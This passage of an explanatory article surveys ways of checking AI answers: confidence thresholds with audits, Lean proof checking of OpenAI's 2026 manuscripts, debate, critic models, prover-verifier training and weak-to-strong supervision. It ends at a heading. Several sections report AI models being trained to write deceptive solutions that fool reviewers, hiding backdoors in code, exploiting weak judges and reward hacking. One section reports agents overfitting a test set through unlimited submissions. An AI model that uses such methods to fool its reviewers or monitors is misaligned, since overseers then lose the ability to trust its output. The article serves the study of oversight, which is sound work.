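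The rule aims to control two error rates: the share of wrong answers that the system accepts on the initial score alone, and the share of right answers that it rejects on that score alone. It also aims to use as few resource-intensive checks as possible, but lowering either error rate usually means sending more answers to those checks.

The best thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing a user a wrong answer costs a company 20 times as much as an expensive check, and throwing away a right answer costs 5 times as much as the check. If a score of 0.97 means a 97% chance of being right, accepting the answer has an expected cost of 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 checks. This is less than the cost of one check, so the company should accept the answer. Accepting costs less than checking when the score is above 0.95, and rejecting costs less than checking when it is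 below 1/5, or 0.2.

This calculation requires the cheap reviewer to have good *calibration*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. It also needs *sharpness*, meaning that many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. For example, a reviewer might score every answer at 0.9 because the author model is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but every answer goes to the expensive check, so the company saves no money.

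The next table applies the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95 to 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. All the numbers are invented, and the expensive check is assumed to make no mistakes.

| Cheap score | Action | Right answers | Wrong answers, calibrated reviewer | Wrong answers, confidently wrong reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Accept | 686 | 14 | 60 |
| 0.2 to 0.95 | Expensive check | 210 | 40 | 30 |
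| Below 0.2 | Reject | 4 | 46 | 10 |

With the calibrated reviewer, the company pays for 250 expensive checks instead of 1,000. Readers receive 896 right answers and 14 wrong ones, an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 10% without review.

### When the cheap reviewer is confidently wrong

The last column shows what could happen with an author model whose mistakes look convincing. The cheap reviewer now scores 60 of the 100 wrong answers above 0.95, and 6.3% of what readers receive is wrong. The company would have trouble noticing, because the number of expensive checks barely changes (240 instead of 250) and the expert who does them never sees those 60 answers.

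For this reason, the method of Kiyani and colleagues also sends a small random share of the confident decisions to the expensive check. If the company in the example audits 5% of the accepted answers, it checks about 37 and finds about 3 wrong. Each wrong answer found above the upper threshold raises that threshold, and wrong answers below it let it drift back down. Over time, the share of wrong answers accepted settles near a target the company chose. The lower threshold adjusts similarly.

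The researchers prove that this keeps both error rates close to their targets, with a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, however bad the cheap reviewer is. The proof does not guarantee savings, because if wrong answers score as high as right ones, the upper threshold has to rise until nearly everything goes to the expensive check. The guarantee on error rates also covers only the average over all questions, so a system could meet a 5% target while accepting 1% of the wrong answers about arithmetic and 40% of those about wiring.

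In one of the experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid one digit at a time, with DeepSeek-Chat as the cheap reviewer. With an expensive check on every move, GPT-4o-mini solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 checks per puzzle. Under the two-threshold rule, with both error targets at 1%, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle, or 46% fewer. With no expensive checks, it solved 33.6%.

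On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, the rule saved less. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 expensive checks per problem, while checking everything gave 63.5% with 2.8. The cheap scores were less decisive there, at an average distance of 0.358 from the midpoint of 0.5, compared with 0.467 on easy problems. In this experiment, the less decisive scores on hard problems led to more use of the expensive check, which costs money but protects the reader.

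A weak reviewer might not do as well with a strong author. GPT-4o-mini was a weak author even then, and DeepSeek-Chat was, if anything, the stronger of the two, so the experiments did not test the situation in the table's last column. The stronger check also had access to the right answers. GPT-4o compared each mathematics result with the answer key, and a program compared each Sudoku digit with the solution. An electrician or a larger model checking advice about cables would have no answer key and would sometimes be wrong.

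### Programs that check proofs

Voting and escalation both need a reviewer that can judge the answer, whereas a proof checker only has to apply a fixed set of rules. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by those rules. Similarly, a short program can confirm that every move in a grandmaster's chess game was legal without being able to play chess well.

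A proof checker rejects plausible mistakes as reliably as obvious ones. It would have rejected GPT-4o's false claim about even sums in the problem about primes, because a false claim has no valid proof.

The author has to do the extra work of spelling everything out for a proof checker. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that developing the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Some arguments are also hard to put into a proof checker's language at all.

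The alternative is to find experts to check the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), a post about the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledged that without expert review it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct. By October the company had far more proofs than experts could read quickly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean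 version.

OpenAI said that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones could contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised another fourteen. Lean catches sign errors, so the faulty argument had presumably not been checked with it.

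Accounts differ on who found the problem. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes the discovery to outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half.

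The formal proofs may not cover the most important results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought seven were notable, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would at least have helped readers see where to begin.

### What a person still has to check

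Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement means what the manuscript claims in English. For example, Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. An author can therefore prove that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the ordinary way will believe something false.

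A statement can also be true because its conditions never apply. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, since there are no such primes. In research mathematics, a definition that is slightly too strict can have the same effect on a theorem many pages later.

Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step. These gaps are easy to search for, and Quartz (2026) reported that there were none in the Lean files for ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August. A mistranslated statement is much harder to find because it produces no warning.

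The risk is greater when one model does all the work. According to OpenAI's account of the August release, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the same model found the arguments, helped people prepare the manuscripts and then wrote the Lean versions. If it misunderstood a problem, the English and formal statements could both contain the same mistake. A person has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem.

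That still leaves far less to check, because the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But the reader needs to know both the subject and the formal language, so a non-expert cannot do the remaining check. Mathematicians also have to judge whether the result is new and important, which a proof checker cannot establish.

The same difficulty would arise outside mathematics, as with the homeowner's question about cable. A programmer could write the wiring rules as formal conditions, and a checker could then confirm that a cable size satisfies them for a given current, length and type of installation. But if the author model had described the cable as running in open air, the check would pass even if part of the real cable ran through insulation.

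## Weak judges given arguments, critiques or easier solutions to check

A stronger model can help a weaker reviewer by giving it something easier to judge than the answer alone. Two strong models might argue for opposite answers, or a strong critic might list the faults it finds. The model that writes the answer can also learn to write solutions that a weak model can check.

These methods save little money because the help comes from a strong model. The experiments are part of *scalable oversight*, which is research on how people, or models they already trust, could supervise more capable AI systems. These papers call the reviewer the *judge*, which can be a person or a model.

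### Two models arguing for opposite answers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a form of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge reads the arguments and picks one. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one model recommends a thin cable to the homeowner, and the other replies that the first has not accounted for the loft insulation the cable will run through. The homeowner cannot calculate a cable size but can check the loft for insulation.

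*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, each question with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Only the debaters, not the judge, had the story. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in the story.

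For comparison, the researchers used *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They assigned the model the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

People who read a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story. The 89% for story readers comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues think it is a little low for the questions they selected. The human judges were 21 paid annotators who had passed a training and selection stage, so ordinary users might do worse. The judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

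The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers discarded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A company could use a judge's confidence to decide which cases to send to an expert.

The judges were weaker than the debaters only in that they had not read the story, since GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, served as both. A small model that has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning is weaker in a quite different way. The result also depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

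Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Choosing drafts this way helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. With a single adviser, it mostly improved the case for wrong answers, perhaps because the models already argued well for right ones. This is a concern for users of chatbots trained on people's approval, since that training rewards convincing answers and users normally hear only one side.

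### When the judge can see the whole problem

A reviewer in a product is usually given the same question as the author model but is less skilled. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered this case as well as the one where a text is hidden from the judge. The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

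In three of the tasks, only the debaters could see an article. Every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better on these tasks with a debate than with neither the debate nor the article. But all the judges did better when they read the article themselves than when they judged a debate about it. If a company can give its weak reviewer the source document, it should probably do that before setting up a debate.

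Five other tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, had no hidden article. Here the researchers compared judging a debate with answering the question directly:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

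The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues regard the two judges in the middle as the most relevant, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges slightly or not at all.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict tended to have no effect or make it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. Krumdick and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers against its own failed attempt at the question.

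Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this is weak evidence for debate, because the adviser in consultancy is wrong half of the time and any judge who trusts it will do badly.

### An adviser that chooses its own answer

Real assistants are right more than half of the time and do not argue for answers assigned to them. Under those conditions, a single adviser can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

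The risk lies in the questions the adviser gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On questions without a hidden article, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the adviser's choice, the judges rejected many more of the adviser's wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

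A judge's overall accuracy can hide the benefit of adding an opponent. In the following example, only the author model's 84% accuracy comes from the study. Suppose a judge with a single adviser accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 77% of the time, and 16% of the answers it accepts are wrong, the same share as before review. If, with an opponent added, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct only 75% of the time, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to about 11%. The second arrangement is better for a reader who sees only accepted answers, despite the judge's lower accuracy.

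### Debates about unfamiliar science

The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and collected 507 judgements from people. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and involved no hidden text. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

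Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, called consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and consultancy does not, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The debate percentages would fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before and 53 right after. A group that size has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

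Results for language models varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Most of the other settings showed no gain comparable to the gain for humans.

A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining language models' judgments helped significantly, even with more judges. When copies of similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer was corrected. Mixed groups showed the opposite pattern. This fits the earlier evidence that similar models share mistakes, and is a reason not to use several copies of one cheap model as a jury.

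### How far ahead the stronger model can be

All these experiments involve a particular judge and a particular debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a general relation between the capability gap and the chance that oversight succeeds. They treat oversight as a contest and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used for chess players:

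chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ) / 400)),

where *E*ₒ is the overseer's score in the contest and *E*ₛ is the score of the model it oversees. With equal scores the overseer wins half the time. If it is 100 points behind, it wins 36% of the time, and at 400 points behind, 9%.

The researchers measured a model's general ability separately from its score in a contest, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's skill in a contest to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A separate line for each role shows which side gains more as models improve.

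They fitted such lines for four games. In debate, judges improved with general ability on most of the question sets, while the debaters' ability to win did not change, which is encouraging. In another game, one model hid a malicious "backdoor" in a program and the other had to find it. The attackers' scores rose faster than the defenders', but only because stronger attackers produced a working backdoor more often. Their working backdoors were no better hidden, unlike the honest mistakes that Zhou and colleagues studied, which were harder to spot when stronger models made them.

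Engels and colleagues also calculate whether a chain of overseers would help, in which a weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Suppose the strongest model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead of it in the contest, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. If a model halfway between them oversees the second step, the overseer is 50 points behind at each step and wins 43% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain works 18% of the time (0.43 × 0.43). With three steps, the chance drops to 16%.

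For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the paper estimates success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The estimated rate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time.

That prediction goes beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart, so predicting results for a gap of 400 assumes that the straight lines continue. The debate results also rest on only 20 questions from each of four question sets, and the models tried to deceive because a prompt told them to. The fits give a rough idea of which side gained more from extra ability among models available in early 2025. Developers could measure the same two slopes for a reviewer on their own task, which would be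 more useful than the paper's percentages.

### Critics that point to the fault

A judge may not need a whole debate if one model can point out what is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Both started from the same partly trained GPT-4 model, so CriticGPT was not weaker than the model it criticised. The weaker judges were the people OpenAI paid to assess ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python.

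To train CriticGPT, the researchers needed code with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that would get high ratings.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, and some of them lacked the necessary knowledge of a particular code library. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This second result is more relevant to ordinary use, because the inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe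 than natural ones.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. Longer critiques found more real problems and more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *c* × number of passages criticised,

where a larger *c* favours longer critiques. They do not know which balance is best.

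Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews by people working alone. However, these contractors could run the code. A non-expert may have no way to tell which criticisms are invented.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater substantially lowered the rating for 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that the critic had already flagged, and reading a critique may itself make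 a rater harsher. Even so, many of the "flawless" answers evidently had faults that the first rater had missed.

### Whether a weak model can use a strong critic

People in the CriticGPT study could check the criticisms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined whether weaker models can do the same. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The comparison condition had no critic.

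The measure was macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score combines the share of those answers that the judge finds with how often the judge is correct when it applies that label.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Author solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
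| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the last two, the critic made no measurable difference. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.)

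Two conditions explain why a critic helped in some pairs and not in others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. For instance, a critic might give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can then work through the code with that input. In the two pairs without a gain, the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, and the judges mostly summarised the disagreement and checked less themselves than they had without a critic. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the split, since it is larger in the last pair than in the third. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, and they did not test questions without a definite answer.

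Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the replies that followed made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had found the same with shorter debates. One critique costs less than a debate, but a strong model's critique still costs far more than a small model's review. The critic has to be better than the judge for this to work, so a company that trusts the critic could use its verdict directly, and the weak judge is worth having when nobody fully trusts the strong model.

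The judge's verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training debaters on the verdicts of a weaker judge that stays fixed. *Reward hacking* means learning to get high scores without doing the task well, and RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI model. The reduction reported in the title is promising, but Carro and colleagues still consider exploitation of the judge an open problem. They cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

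### Training the author to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed the author model instead. They first trained a GPT-4-type model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

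The researchers then trained the author together with a much smaller reviewer, in rounds:

1. The reviewer learns from solutions to one half of the problems, with equal numbers right and wrong, to score the right ones higher.
2. The author practises on the other half. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful", which means writing right solutions that the reviewer scores highly, or "sneaky", which means writing wrong solutions that the reviewer scores highly.
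3. The researchers add the new solutions to the reviewer's training material. Both models go back to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The sneaky solutions reveal mistakes the reviewer has been missing. Later reviewers are therefore harder to fool, and the helpful author has to satisfy these better reviewers.

The reward in the second step explains why the solutions become easier to follow. Let *d* be the reviewer's score for a solution minus its average score for the author's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

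*d*, if *d* is above 0 and the solution is right (for the helpful author) or wrong (for the sneaky one);

−*d*, if *d* is above 0 and the solution is the opposite;

−1, if *d* is 0 or less.

A correct solution from the helpful author receives a reward of 0.8 if the small reviewer model scores it 0.8 above average, but −1 if the reviewer finds it less convincing than average. This strongly discourages the author from using correct arguments that the reviewer cannot follow. A different reward that put correctness first led to less steady progress.

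Training worked when the reviewer was much smaller than the author, having used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the author's computing power in its original training. When the reviewer had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the reviewer was as large as the author, it did not become harder to fool, and the author's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other settings would have made training work in these cases. But if the finding holds, it is one of the few results in which a much smaller reviewer does better than one of equal size.

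By the end, people could judge the helpful author's solutions about as accurately as those of the untrained model, and the author solved many more problems than it had at the start. But it solved fewer than the version trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. A company that competes on accuracy scores would have to accept lower scores to give its customers answers they can check.

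The training also produced a model that is good at deceiving. Its sneaky solutions at first contained several obvious mistakes, but later contained a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of them in later rounds, although the researchers warn that this finding came from a pilot study that may have had design flaws.

It is uncertain how much this would help the homeowner. The method needs many problems with known answers. Most adults can also do school mathematics given enough time, so the 45-second limit tested whether people could check quickly, not whether they could check something they do not understand.

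The later paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving from explaining. It leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a reviewer can check. The solver's accuracy does not suffer, because the training does not reward it for being simple. In theory, the translator's best strategy is to produce solutions that are both checkable and faithful to the original, so it would carry mistakes over instead of hiding them. The paper reports better legibility only qualitatively, without a measured gain, and leaves tests with human readers to future work.

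## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A weaker model can affect a strong model's answers during training, long before anyone reviews them. Companies train chatbots partly on labelled examples, such as pairs of replies marked to show which is better. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so a company might have a small model label the examples used to train a strong one. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong supervision*.

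The strong model may also learn the small model's mistakes. Suppose a small model marks 10,000 pieces of wiring advice as good or bad and always ignores thermal insulation. A strong model trained on these marks might learn to give good advice, since most of the marks are right and it already knows a lot about wiring. But it might instead learn to give advice that the small model would mark as good, and stop mentioning insulation. A fault learned in training could affect every homeowner who asks, so it could do more harm than a reviewer missing a fault in one answer.

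Researchers study weak-to-strong training for the same reason they study debate and critiques. They use debate and critiques to improve the weak supervisor's judgements, but in weak-to-strong training they try to produce a good model from flawed ones.

### Teacher, student and ceiling

The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI first released in December 2023. They used models from the GPT-4 family that had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants. The largest had taken roughly ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did the following:

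1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

They then tested all three on questions with known answers and calculated the *performance gap recovered*:

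PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number. PGR does not show how large the gap between teacher and ceiling was. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, although a one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

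### Large gains on some tasks and small ones on chat

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Yes-or-no answers on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
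| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student are close in size |
| Chat preferences | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The chat result is the most relevant to products, because companies train chatbots using models that predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues took it as a sign that ordinary training on human feedback may work poorly once models are more capable than the people rating them.

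In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap than smaller students with the same teacher. Some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

### Letting the student overrule its teacher

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tests by giving weight to the student's own opinion. For each example, they replaced the teacher's label with a mixture:

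target = (1 − *α*) × teacher's label + *α* × student's own answer.

The teacher's label is a probability between 0 and 1, and the method rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the student gives it 10%, which rounds to 0. With *α* = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training then pulls the student's answer only from 0.1 towards 0.2, whereas plain training would pull it towards 0.8. *α* starts at 0, so that the student first learns from the teacher what the task is, and rises to its full value over the first fifth of training.

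With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and it hurt results on some tests, including ones where bigger models do worse even with correct labels. This is probably because the method reinforces the student's confident answers even when they are wrong. The rounding rule assumes that half of the answers are "yes", which suits balanced yes-or-no tests but not open-ended writing.

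In chess, training a slightly larger model on the small model's labels, then a still larger one on that model's labels, worked better. This method helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on chat preferences. For chat preferences, extra training on the conversations without their ratings raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

A model can learn to answer correctly from labels that are often wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large model has already picked up most of the relevant knowledge from the text it was trained on, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do.

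The student is more likely to learn the teacher's mistakes if they follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher gets 30% of its labels wrong at random. For every kind of question, 70% of the labels are right, so no pattern fits them better than answering correctly. But if the wrong labels are exactly the cases that involve insulation, then "answer correctly unless there is insulation" fits the labels perfectly, and a strong student can learn it.

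Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified set-up where the student could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly, and the student hardly improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's verdict, such as "I think this is correct". The student could then match the teacher's labels just by repeating the verdict, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even the method that gives weight to the student's own answers averaged only about 0.05, compared with 0.8 on the original tasks.

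The students in the main experiments also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers on more questions than the teachers got right, which is only possible if they shared some wrong answers. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language tests, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real weak supervisor does not have.

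Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to learn them. A small model's errors are apparently hard for a large model to predict, at least from a limited number of examples.

### What theory adds

Several mathematical papers have since tried to explain these gains using much simpler models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's gain to how far its predictions differ from the teacher's. Suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a student disagrees with it on 16. If the student is right on 13 of those and wrong on 3, it scores 80, which is 10 more than if it had agreed with the teacher on every question.

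The student therefore needs some reason not to copy the teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the reasons earlier papers proposed: the student has more capacity than its teacher, the training rules discourage complicated solutions, or training stops early. It adds that a limited number of labels may not contain enough information for the student to reproduce the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports the same rise and fall that Burns and colleagues found, this time in a simple network with plenty of data. The network corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make it worse.

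*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's in the networks it analyses. Under those conditions, cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. But *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that while a student can filter out a teacher's random noise, it loses any part of the problem that the teacher has no way to represent. In the wiring example, a student trained on the labels of a teacher that ignores insulation would ignore it too.

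These results explain why a student can do better than its teacher, but they concern networks far simpler than language models, so they can't be used to predict how much better a language model student would do.

### Nine AI agents look for a better method

Learning preferences between chat replies from a weaker model's labels was still difficult in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published that April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion) as the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the student trained on correct labels (a PGR of 0.23).

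They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy, or agent, had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. The agents could submit predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Without the different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

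The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit an unlimited number of times, which let them keep whatever happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set part of development. The true figure for new chat questions could well be lower than 0.97.

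### How one of the methods works

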